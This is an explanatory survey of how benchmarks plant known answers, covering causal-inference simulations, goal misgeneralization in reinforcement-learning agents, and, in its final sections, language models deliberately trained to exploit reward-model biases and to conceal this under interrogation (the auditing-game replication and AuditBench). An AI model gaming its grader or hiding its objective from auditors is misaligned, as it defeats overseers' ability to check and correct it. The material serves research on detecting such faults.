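A neighbouring field had a more embarrassing problem. In causal discovery, the task is to work out which variables cause which, and the answer is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Few real datasets come with a known graph, so researchers draw a random graph, give each arrow a random strength and simulate data from it. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that data made in this way often reveal the direction of the arrows through something irrelevant. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, one whose arrows never lead back to where they started.)

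Take a single arrow from A to B, where B = wA + N and N is independent noise. Then

Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(N).

If w is above 1 or below −1, B must vary more than A. Researchers often draw w uniformly from the ranges −2 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 2, so it falls outside ±1 two-thirds of the time, and the noise makes B even more likely to vary more than A. Variance also builds up along a chain of arrows. Effects therefore tend to vary more than their causes, so sorting the variables by variance gives a good guess at the causal order.

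Reisach and colleagues measured this with varsortability, roughly the share of directed paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 1 means variance reveals the whole causal order, and 0.5 means it is no help. Their simulated linear graphs averaged more than 0.94. They also wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. The program matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two more sophisticated methods with strong published results.

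Both methods did badly when every variable was rescaled to have the same variance. Rescaling shouldn't affect a method that detects causes, because the variance of a real measurement depends on its units. Recording a distance in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million. On a real dataset of protein signals, varsortability was 0.57, and the methods that had excelled on simulated data did not consistently outperform the others.

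This can happen without anyone cheating, because NOTEARS and GOLEM search for a graph that fits the data, and when effects have high variance, the early steps of the search tend to favour arrows that point the right way. Reisach and colleagues agree with the methods' inventors that the original results were surprising. The mistake was to treat those results as evidence about causal discovery in general. A simple baseline would have revealed this with little effort, and might reveal the same mistake in a benchmark of planted objectives.

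Even after the finished data are rescaled, neighbouring variables in a simulated chain tend to be more strongly correlated further down the chain, which still reveals the chain's direction. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposed rescaling each variable as soon as it is generated, before it can influence the next. In commonly used settings, this also removed a second clue, how well each variable can be predicted from all the others.

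But Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, found that the second clue reappeared in reverse on denser graphs. Another repair had produced a reversed pattern as strong as the original. Designers also can't simply copy the amount of varsortability found in nature, because it varies widely. Herman and colleagues cite earlier work on two real systems, a set of river flows and a laboratory apparatus with known causes, which lay at opposite extremes.

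### Keeping more of the real data

If the invented outcomes are the problem, one response is to invent less. Curth and colleagues describe a simple way to do this. Take real outcomes from people who had no treatment, use them as Y(0), and add an invented effect:

Y(1) = Y(0) + τ(x).

The baseline outcomes are then as complicated as real ones, and the designer has exact control over the function that contestants have to find. However, the effect is still made up. Adding a simple effect to a complicated baseline gives direct methods the same kind of advantage that helped causal forest rank first on the modified IHDP data.

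Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, found a case in which even the effect did not have to be planted. They took three randomized trials, one of HIV drugs and two of cash bonuses for unemployed people who found work, and used a measurement taken before treatment began as the outcome. A bonus can't change what a person earned before anyone offered it, so the true effect is zero for every participant.

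The correct answer in these trials is indisputably zero, so a program that always reported zero would score perfectly. CausalFM, a neural network trained in advance on many simulated datasets, had smaller errors than causal forest in all three trials. On the 2016 competition data, where the effects are not zero, its mean squared error was almost three times causal forest's. The trials also assigned treatment at random, so they test for false alarms and provide little evidence of how well a method removes confounding.

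A more ambitious approach fits a model to a complete real dataset and uses it to generate outcomes. *RealCause* (Neal, Huang and Raghupathi, 2020) keeps the real covariates and trains neural networks to estimate how likely each person was to receive treatment and how outcomes are distributed for people with given covariates and treatment. The networks can then generate outcomes for the same person with and without treatment, so the true effect in the generated data is known.

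Neal and colleagues checked whether their generated data were realistic with two-sample tests, which look for evidence that two sets of records come from different distributions. The tests found no significant difference between real and generated treatments, or between real and generated outcomes. Neal and colleagues point out that such tests can lose power when the data have many covariates, so they also tested treatment and outcome without the covariates. A generated dataset that passes may still differ from the real one in ways the tests were too weak to detect.

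RealCause has three knobs, which control overlap, how much the effect varies between people, and its overall size. For overlap, it replaces each person's probability of treatment p with

p′ = bp + (1 − b) × (1 if p ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0).

With b = 1, nothing changes. With b = 0.5, a treatment probability of 0.8 becomes 0.9 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.1. With b = 0, the covariates completely determine who gets treated. Adjusting a setting like b makes the data more useful for finding where a method fails, but it also makes them less like the real data, and that resemblance was the reason for calling them realistic.

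The realism tests have a deeper limit, since they can only compare what someone observed, and nobody observed both outcomes for one person. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds* notes that RealCause draws a person's two outcomes independently. If each has a standard deviation of σ among people with the same covariates, and ρ is the correlation between them, then the variance of the individual effect is

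Var(Y(1) − Y(0)) = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

With σ = 10, the individual effects have a standard deviation of about 14 if ρ = 0, as in RealCause, but about 4.5 if ρ = 0.9. A patient who would do unusually well with a drug would often do unusually well without it, so a positive correlation seems more likely. Both values of ρ produce identical observed data, so no two-sample test could distinguish them. The choice of ρ doesn't affect the average effect or the CATE, but it matters when scoring estimates of individual effects.

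Curth and colleagues also worry that such a benchmark will favour the methods most like the model that generated it. This worry applies to RealCause. When Neal and colleagues fed treatment into an ordinary network along with the covariates, the network tended to underestimate the effect, so they gave it separate branches for treated and untreated outcomes, as in TARNet. They had discovered the underestimate on semi-synthetic data with known effects, the older kind of benchmark that RealCause was meant to replace.

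Jung and colleagues tested TARNet and causal forest on several kinds of data. The table gives their mean squared errors, which can be compared only within a row because the units differ between rows.

| Test data | Causal forest | TARNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 competition | 8.30 | 9.44 |
| RealCause, job training with PSID comparison group | 439 million | 131 million |
| RealCause, job training with CPS comparison group | 96.3 million | 49.2 million |
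| HIV trial, true effect zero | 0.0159 | 0.0692 |
| Pennsylvania bonus trial, true effect zero | 0.0110 | 0.0993 |
| Illinois bonus trial, true effect zero | 0.0231 | 0.0239 |

TARNet won only on the two datasets that a TARNet-like model generated. The best method of all on the PSID data was CFRNet, a close relative of TARNet. These results are consistent with favouritism but don't prove it. A different kind of method won on the CPS data, and TARNet's errors on the PSID data varied enormously between repetitions. The job-training data may also suit TARNet for some other reason.

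### Can a fitted simulation choose the best method?

An applied researcher might only want to know which method works best on her own dataset. She could fit a simulation to that data and use whichever estimator does best in the simulation. *Synth-Validation* (2017) proposed a version of this that chooses several possible average effects, fits a model to the data consistent with each effect, and tests the candidate methods on samples from all the models. *Validating Causal Inference Methods* (Parikh, 2022) introduced Credence, which uses a deep generative model to make data "virtually indistinguishable" from the researcher's own.

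Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018) had already tested two earlier forms of the idea in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, with discouraging results. In the placebo design, the researcher takes only untreated people, labels some of them as treated using a rule estimated from the real treatment decisions, and checks which estimators correctly find no effect. In the structured design, the researcher approximates each variable with a standard distribution, such as a bell curve for the logarithm of earnings, and simulates new people from those distributions.

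The reason either can fail is visible in the formula for mean squared error:

MSE = bias² + variance.

Suppose estimator A has a bias of 1 and a variance of 1, while B has no bias and a variance of 1.44. B is better because its mean squared error is 1.44, while A's is 2. If the simulation reproduces both variances but misses A's bias, A appears to have an error of 1 and the researcher picks A. Advani and colleagues prove that, even with two estimators and well-behaved errors, a simulation is guaranteed to choose correctly only if it reproduces both the biases and the order of the variances. In two simple examples of their own, both designs chose the better estimator less than 3% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

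This condition is hard to meet. A researcher who knew each estimator's bias on her data could subtract it and would hardly need to choose between them.

Advani and colleagues also tried both designs on data from the National Supported Work programme, a job-training scheme. Places had been assigned at random, so the researchers could work out how the estimators really performed. When the aim was to minimize bias, using the simulations to choose an estimator worked no better than choosing at random, and often worse. In two of three cases, the simulated rankings were negatively correlated with the true one. In one case, the estimator chosen this way had on average at least 30 times the bias of the best.

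They did better on mean squared error, which depended mostly on variance in these data, but the chosen estimator could still have twice the error of the best one. A simple bootstrap, which needs no invented outcomes, was at least as good and often much better.

Parikh reports that Credence accurately assessed the relative performance of methods, both in simulations and in two applications with real data. Its flexible model should avoid some of the errors of a crude approximation, which were one cause of the failures that Advani and colleagues found. Researchers still have to get the biases right, and a bias from an unrecorded confounder leaves no distinctive trace in the data that the model learns from. Advani and colleagues advise using several estimators and looking at how much their estimates differ, which still seems sensible for a researcher with a single dataset.

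### Taking the answer from an experiment

Using data from randomized trials avoids invented outcomes. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, start from a trial and discard some participants in a biased way, so that the rest of the data looks observational.

Suppose a trial has 200 healthy and 200 sick patients and treats half of each group. From the healthy patients, the researcher keeps 20 of the 100 treated and 80 of the 100 untreated. From the sick patients, she keeps 80 treated and 20 untreated. This is the same imbalance that made a helpful drug look harmful in the earlier example, but here every outcome is real, and the full trial provides an unbiased estimate of the average effect for scoring the contestants.

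Gentzel and colleagues compared seven methods on 37 datasets drawn from trials, simulators, real computer systems, and observational data with simulated outcomes. The methods' performance differed notably between these sources, which is a reason to distrust a ranking based on only one.

Biased sampling has drawbacks. In the example, it discards half the patients. The trial only estimates the average effect, with a margin of error, and doesn't give the effect on each person. The researcher also still decides how the confounding works. Because she bases it on recorded covariates, ignorability holds again, whereas real doctors may choose treatments for reasons that nobody recorded.

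An older design does include reasons of that kind. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde took the treated participants from the National Supported Work experiment and replaced the experimental control group with people from two general surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). He found that many standard methods could not recover the effect measured in the experiment.

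Nobody designed the differences between the trainees and the people in the surveys, so this is a more realistic test than any simulation. It is also harder to interpret, because when a method misses the experimental answer, the method may be poor or the surveys may lack a variable that every method needs. Neal and colleagues leave hidden confounders out of their benchmark for this reason. Economists have also reanalysed LaLonde's data for decades, so anyone who tries a new method on the data can look up the answer first, and may keep adjusting the analysis until the result matches it.

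A few datasets come close to recording both potential outcomes. The Twins data use one twin's outcome as a stand-in for what would have happened to the other, but twins are different people, and the usual version of the data still relies on a simulated rule for who received treatment. Curth and colleagues mention software systems, which can run twice under different settings, and suggest that measurements before and after a fast-acting treatment might also serve. Such cases are rare, and researchers can't adjust the data's properties.

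Karavani and colleagues proposed a contest whose answers would be secret because nobody had published them yet. They based it on CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. CASP's organizers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine, give contestants the amino acid sequences, and have independent assessors compare the predictions with the structures once they are known.

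In the causal version, a trusted body would collect information on medical trials that were about to report. For a limited time, teams could use each trial's design and a database of ordinary patient records. They would choose the patients, covariates and method, then submit an estimate for assessors to compare with the trial's result. This would answer all three of Karavani and colleagues' objections to simulated competitions, since the teams would do the whole analysis, the variables would have real meanings, and the assumptions would not be guaranteed to hold.

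It would also be slow. Only a few suitable trials finish at any one time, so a team could win by luck. Contestants would have to do far more work than in a competition that already struggled to attract them, and organizers could not tell from a wrong answer which step had failed. Karavani and colleagues suggest that teams submit their analyses in separate modules, which organizers could recombine as they did after the 2016 competition. Even then, organizers would have only a handful of trials on which to compare the combinations.

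### Why simulation remains useful

Curth and colleagues think researchers should keep using simulated outcomes, which they consider particularly useful for learning why methods perform differently. In their own study, they could explain TARNet's lead over causal forest because they knew the formulas and could change one and run everything again. On real data, they would have seen that one method did better but could not have tested why.

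Simulation lets researchers change a problem gradually, which Karavani and colleagues compare to raising the dose of a drug and recording the response. They recommend scoring each data-generating process separately, because averaging across them can hide a method that excels on one kind of problem. Advani and colleagues have doubts about using simulations to choose an estimator, but they also think varying the simulation's parameters is more promising.

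TARNet and causal forest differ in both their learning algorithm and their strategy, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Curth and colleagues recommend comparing a new strategy with older strategies that use the same learning algorithm, or a new algorithm with older ones that use the same strategy. They also want authors to disclose any advantage they know a dataset gives one of the methods.

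Jung and colleagues used simulation to study networks pretrained on many simulated datasets. They built artificial populations in which a confounder influenced both treatment and outcome. In one test they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome without changing the treatment effect, and in another they doubled the treatment effect. A good method's estimate should stay the same in the first test and double in the second. CausalPFN's estimates often changed when the effect had not, and Do-PFN's estimates tracked the doubled effect poorly. Real data could not have separated these two faults, because nobody can reverse the confounding in a real population while holding the treatment effect fixed.

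## How is a proxy goal planted in a reinforcement-learning agent?

To plant a wrong goal in a reinforcement-learning agent, researchers pick an intended goal and a proxy, then train the agent in episodes where pursuing either one earns the same reward. They then test the agent in episodes where the two goals call for different behaviour.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed an experiment of this kind in 2019, before anyone had demonstrated goal misgeneralization in a deep reinforcement-learning agent. An agent would learn to solve small mazes in which a green arrow always marked the exit. It would then be placed in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. If it got lost, its skill had not carried over. If it went to the exit, it had learned the intended goal, and if it went to the arrow, it had learned a proxy.

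Hubinger worried that such a result could be trivial, since it is unsurprising when an agent trained on two indistinguishable goals learns the unintended one. A more natural environment would contain many unplanned proxies. But the experimenter has to guess the likely proxies in advance and design a test that separates each one from the intended goal, which is much easier in a simple game.

### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

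Langosco and colleagues ran a version of the maze experiment and three others with the same basic design. They adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. An agent that trains on only a few levels can memorize sequences of moves and simply fail when something changes, so these agents trained on 100,000 levels. Training ran for 200 million steps and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

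| Experiment | In training | In the test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Went to the right-hand end |
| Maze, first version | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem |
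| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

The second maze removes location as a clue, so the agent has to follow either colour or shape. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because the training reward fitted "collect yellow things" and "collect lines" equally well.

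In the keys and chests game, the proxy goal of collecting keys differed from the intended goal of opening chests even during training. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent that concentrated on finding them did well. In the test, half the keys were useless and collecting them only delayed the reward, but the agent went out of its way to get them all. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

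### Measuring the goal afterwards

The researchers controlled which goals were indistinguishable during training, but the learning process determined which one the agent acquired. Moving the coin was not enough to identify that goal, because the agent might have been trying either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level.

So Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

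The same network contained a second proxy. The training algorithm has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, before passing through it. In 950 images from different stages of the game, the presence of the coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimate. An auditor who inspected only the critic would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall and wrongly predict that it would stop there. A benchmark's answer key therefore has to specify whether it describes the agent's behaviour or some part of the network.

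"Go right" is also a slight simplification. An agent running right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level.

Scoring a detector also requires deciding which agents count as having misgeneralized. To test whether an agent is still pursuing a goal, Langosco and colleagues compare how well two kinds of model explain its path: an "agent" that heads for some goal, and a "device" that reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from an "agent", and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorized route. The researchers knew the goals for certain because they had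 written the rules that generated these paths, but they could not have this certainty with a trained network. They also say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

The agent must also earn low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define what counts as low. This hardly matters in CoinRun, where the agent either gets the coin or doesn't. But if an agent opens every chest after wasting time on useless keys, whether its reward counts as low could depend on the chosen threshold.

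### Ambiguity as a knob

Designers can vary how strongly training favours the intended goal, much as causal competitions vary the strength of confounding. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it in the test, and increasing that percentage helped further. In the first maze, they varied how far the cheese could be from the upper right corner by placing it anywhere within a region there of size 1 to 16. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

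Later experiments found that the necessary share depends on the environment, so the problem is not always as easy to fix as the 2% result suggested. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the intended goal. The paper varies the share of such levels in training, α, from 0.001% to 10% in three grid worlds, and also tests 0 and 100%. With standard training, agents in a cheese-in-the-corner maze and a keys and chests game kept misgeneralizing until α reached about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough.

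Their theory explains why a few distinguishing levels may not help. Scale rewards so that every episode scores between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

Real training stops at an agent whose average score is within some small ε of the maximum. If α is no larger than ε, that agent could always pursue the proxy. For example, if α is 2%, an average score within 5 percentage points of the maximum doesn't rule this out. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

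Whether the agent learns the proxy goal may also depend on how long training lasts. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simplified version of the cheese-in-the-corner game. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. It went straight to the cheese only in the last stage.

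The theory behind this experiment treats learning as a trade-off between regret G, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible, and complexity λ. A low λ means, roughly, that many settings of the network's parameters produce almost the same behaviour. After n episodes, an idealized learner prefers the solution with the smaller value of

nG + λ log n.

Suppose that the proxy is simpler than the intended goal by Δλ, and that pursuing it costs an average of c on each distinguishing level. Its extra regret is then αc, and the learner switches to the intended goal when

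n / log n = Δλ / (αc).

Halving α slightly more than doubles the number of episodes needed for the switch, and with α = 0 the switch never happens. Elliott and colleagues derived this trade-off for a Bayesian learner, and nobody has worked out exactly how it relates to ordinary training. But their agents moved from simple to complex behaviour in sudden steps, and the estimated complexity jumped at each step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise found that much longer training made agents slightly more robust in the dish game.

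If this holds more widely, a benchmark designer could get both proxy-seekers and agents with the intended goal by saving copies of an agent at different points in one training run. These copies would be unusually well matched for comparison, although the later ones would have trained for longer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to find distinguishing levels without knowing the proxy. During training, an automated adversary searches for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese far from the corner have high regret, so the adversary tends to select them. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, agents trained this way learned the intended goal with α at 1%, where standard training failed. The strongest version worked in all three games at every α above zero they tried.

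That version had an unrealistic advantage because it calculated the best possible score for each level exactly. When the same adversary had to estimate that score in the keys and chests game, it did worse than standard training. The method also needs a reward that is still correct on the unusual levels. An auditor could use a similar search to find levels that expose a trained agent's proxy goal, but would face the same two difficulties.

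### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

A designer who could predict the result of training would be closer to planting the goal she wants. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in sequence. Brown and Young then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in new mazes to see which one the agent reached first.

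Training did not specify how the agents should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice for about 90% of held-out pairs. An answer key for such an agent can therefore be a ranking of objects, which holds more information than the name of a single goal.

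The agents usually followed shape more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute this to the known tendencies of convolutional networks, which process images through layers of small filters. That can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues used convolutional networks too. The two experiments differed in their objects, image sizes and network details, so a designer can't use either result to predict which feature an agent will follow in a new game.

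To predict preferences from training alone, Brown and Young gave every feature a salience, which measures how readily an agent comes to value it. In a simplified form of their model, the value that training on a red cross gives to a blue cross, as a fraction of the red cross's own value, is

s²(cross) / (s²(cross) + s²(red)).

If the cross shape had a salience of 2 and red a salience of 1, a blue cross would get 80% of the red cross's value and a red ring 20%. The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. After being fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages.

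An agent trained on one object and then on another often still tended to pursue features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second. Someone who plants a goal in an already trained agent may therefore get a mixture of old and new goals. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, in one game and with one network design, so the saliences they found may not carry over to other settings.

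### Benchmarks for detecting the wrong goal

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built a detection benchmark called Polynomaly from agents with a related fault, specification gaming, which they produced by deliberately giving the agents wrong rewards. In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten the average commute, but the agents were rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge their car onto the highway, while those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp. The other cars then never had to slow down, but the stopped car's passengers never reached their destination.

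A detector receives one trusted agent that people have checked and found acceptable, and must identify which of the other agents are problematic. One of the three researchers labelled the agents by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases. The baseline detectors let an unknown agent act, calculate what the trusted agent would have done in the same situations, and measure the distance between the two agents' behaviour. Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, which is 50% for guessing.

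| Task and fault in the reward | Agents (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon distance | Mean Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
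| Covid policy, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task, and none was best on every task. The samples are too small for finer comparisons. The Covid task has 6 problematic agents and 7 acceptable ones, or 42 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair moves the score by 2.4 points.

Network size could also reveal which agents pursue the proxy goal. Pan and colleagues varied network size to produce their agents, and the larger networks were more likely to exploit a bad reward. A detector might then score well by detecting differences in size or skill. A baseline given only the size of each network would test for this, much as sorting by variance exposed a similar problem in causal discovery.

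The company Aligned AI took a different approach in its *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, which tests image classifiers. In the labelled training images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces the word "SAD", so a classifier could learn to read either the face or the text. A program has to learn both as separate classifiers, so neither alone is the correct answer, and a person can then say which one was intended.

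The program also gets unlabelled images, some of which pair a face with the wrong word. The share of these mismatches, called the mix rate, can be adjusted. A program that learned to read the text twice, instead of reading the text and the face, would still average 75% on a balanced test because the face and the word agree half the time, so only scores above that mean much. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. A reader asked what would stop contestants from cropping each image into a face and a caption, and the reply was that they would be asked not to. Cropping gives the program the two candidate goals, which it was supposed to find itself as the hard part of the task.

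Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested detectors on the CoinRun agent. They wanted the agent to hand control to an expert when it met something unfamiliar, such as a coin in the middle of a level. The expert was a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins. Calling the expert at every step would always help, so they compared detectors that called it equally often.

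Trinh and colleagues' first detectors called the expert when the agent was unsure which move to make. This worked better than never calling the expert, but most of the calls came at the far right wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. An agent confidently pursuing a proxy has no reason to be uncertain when it sees the coin. They then used an anomaly detector, which learns what normal observations look like and flags unusual ones. It worked better on the agent's internal activity than on the raw images. But calling the expert at random moments worked about as well as the best of these methods and clearly better than the ones based on uncertainty.

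To find out how much better a detector could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more detectors on the test levels, which a real developer could not do. One received the game's images and called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal activity and called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump. Both far outperformed the earlier methods, but the second seems to have done so without detecting the coin.

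Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal activity doesn't represent the coin, because training never required the agent to tell the coin from the end of the level. This fits the critic's lack of response to the coin, but not the finding that the original agent missed fewer coins than an agent blind to them would have. If they are right, a white-box tool could search for a conflict between the coin and the right-hand end and find nothing, because the network never learned about the coin. *YRC-Bench* (2025) has since extended this kind of test to grid navigation, other Procgen games and robot control with language instructions, again using simulated experts that trained on the test environments.

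## How is a proxy objective planted in a language model, and did the model learn it?

Researchers plant a proxy goal in a game-playing agent by choosing its training levels. For a language model, they usually generate thousands of texts that describe the unwanted behaviour or show a model engaging in it, then fine-tune an existing model (continue its training) on those texts.

### A model that exploits its grader

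In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. A reward model is an automated grader trained to imitate human ratings, and developers use its scores as the reward when they train a chatbot. If the reward model gives high scores to something people don't like, the chatbot can get more reward by producing it, a fault known as reward-model sycophancy.

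Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that anyone could study such a model. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chatbot whose weights Meta has released. First they trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases in reward models across the industry. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and penalize health advice that tells people to see a doctor.

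The next stage trained the model to act on this information. Sheshadri and colleagues sampled six responses to each of many ordinary chat prompts. For four of the six, they gave the model hidden instructions to maximize its reward-model score and wrote the opening lines of a private plan for exploiting the biases. The other two had neither. They then deleted the plans and had another model count the biases each response exploited. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, to make the two responses that exploited the most biases more likely relative to the two that exploited the fewest.

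The last stage was concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude question the Llama model in many different ways to elicit confessions. They paired these confessions with evasive answers and used DPO again to favour the evasive answers. Before this stage, when a user asked why the model had expressed a probability as odds, its answer cited biases in reward models. Afterwards, it called the format "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". The confession rate fell to nearly zero in 100 automated interrogations, even when the interrogator knew the biases or could write the first words of the model's reply.

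### Many habits or one objective?

A model that puts chocolate in salad dressing and film recommendations in science lessons might have learned either a list of separate habits or a single objective, to do whatever reward models rate highly, which it applies to the biases described in the documents. Its behavior on the biases used in preference training would be the same in either case.

To tell them apart, Sheshadri and colleagues kept five biases out of the preference training. They filtered out every response in which one of the five was present or could have been. The model had therefore seen descriptions of these biases in the documents, but preference training never rewarded it for exploiting them. If it had only picked up habits from the other 46, preference training should have left its behaviour on the five unchanged. If it had learned to exploit reward models in general, it could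 work out what to do from the documents. (The one bias not counted here appears to be a supposed dislike of responses that admit to flaws in training, which the concealment stage dealt with.)

The test used 100 prompts per bias, written so that exploiting the bias would be obviously inappropriate. After DPO, the model exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more often than it had after training on the documents alone. Concealment training did not undo this increase. The document-trained model is the right comparison because documents can change a model's behaviour even without preference training.

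When Sheshadri and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead, which simply trains the model to reproduce the high-scoring responses, it exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than before. They suggest that their filter was leaky. Suppose recommending films was a held-out bias, and some responses slipped through in which a recommendation would have been possible but was missing. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes

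−log π(y⁺),

where π(y⁺) is the probability that the model gives to the good response y⁺. This trains the model to reproduce everything about y⁺, including the missing recommendation. DPO minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where y⁻ is the worse response, π₀ is the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If neither response recommends a film, the omission affects both terms about equally and mostly cancels out. What remains is the difference between them, which is that y⁺ exploits more biases. If this explanation is right, supervised fine-tuning might do better with a cleaner filter. The advantage of DPO also rests on one model and five held-out biases.

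Held-out biases show that the model learned more than a list of trained habits, but it might have learned only to do whatever the Oxford study lists, without aiming to satisfy reward models in general. In a further test that bears on this, Sheshadri and colleagues showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a preference for bullet points. The article attributed the preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. They then asked the model about an unrelated article. A model that aims to satisfy reward models should use bullet points more when the earlier article attributes the preference to reward models.

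This difference grew only slightly in the Llama model, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, but it grew by 11 percentage points over training in the version built on Anthropic's Haiku model. The evidence that the Llama replication learned an objective about reward models is therefore weaker than its behaviour on held-out biases suggests.

The early confessions also suggest that the objective had limited influence on the model's behaviour. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit to flaws in training. A model that consistently pursued high scores should have kept quiet without further training, but this one confessed readily, and in one conversation it even mentioned the penalty while confessing. This doesn't show that the model lacked the objective, because its interrogators were trying hard to extract confessions.

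Sheshadri and colleagues also found some evidence inside the network, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model cited a country's population for no reason, when it used needless decimals, when it urged people to vote, and on the training documents. This suggests that the behaviours share some internal mechanisms, but the same feature responds to chemistry and technology in the original Llama, so it isn't specific to pleasing the grader. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and check whether all the biases weaken together.

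### AuditBench's two recipes

A single model can't show how a detection method performs on different faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models based on the same Llama model. The set has one model for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training. Every model plays PRISM-4, a fictional chatbot made by a company called Nexus Research.

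One method is transcript distillation. Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude play the role of PRISM-4, with secret instructions to show the behaviour, while another model talked to it in up to 3,000 scenarios. Some were borderline cases in which the behaviour should not appear, to help define its limits. The researchers added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that Llama would behave normally most of the time, and fine-tuned it on all 6,000.

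The other method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on descriptions of the behaviour without any demonstrations. Claude wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4, along with about ten specific facts, and a smaller Claude model expanded this material into 40,000 documents. In later tests, the system prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4, and the model behaves as described in the documents.

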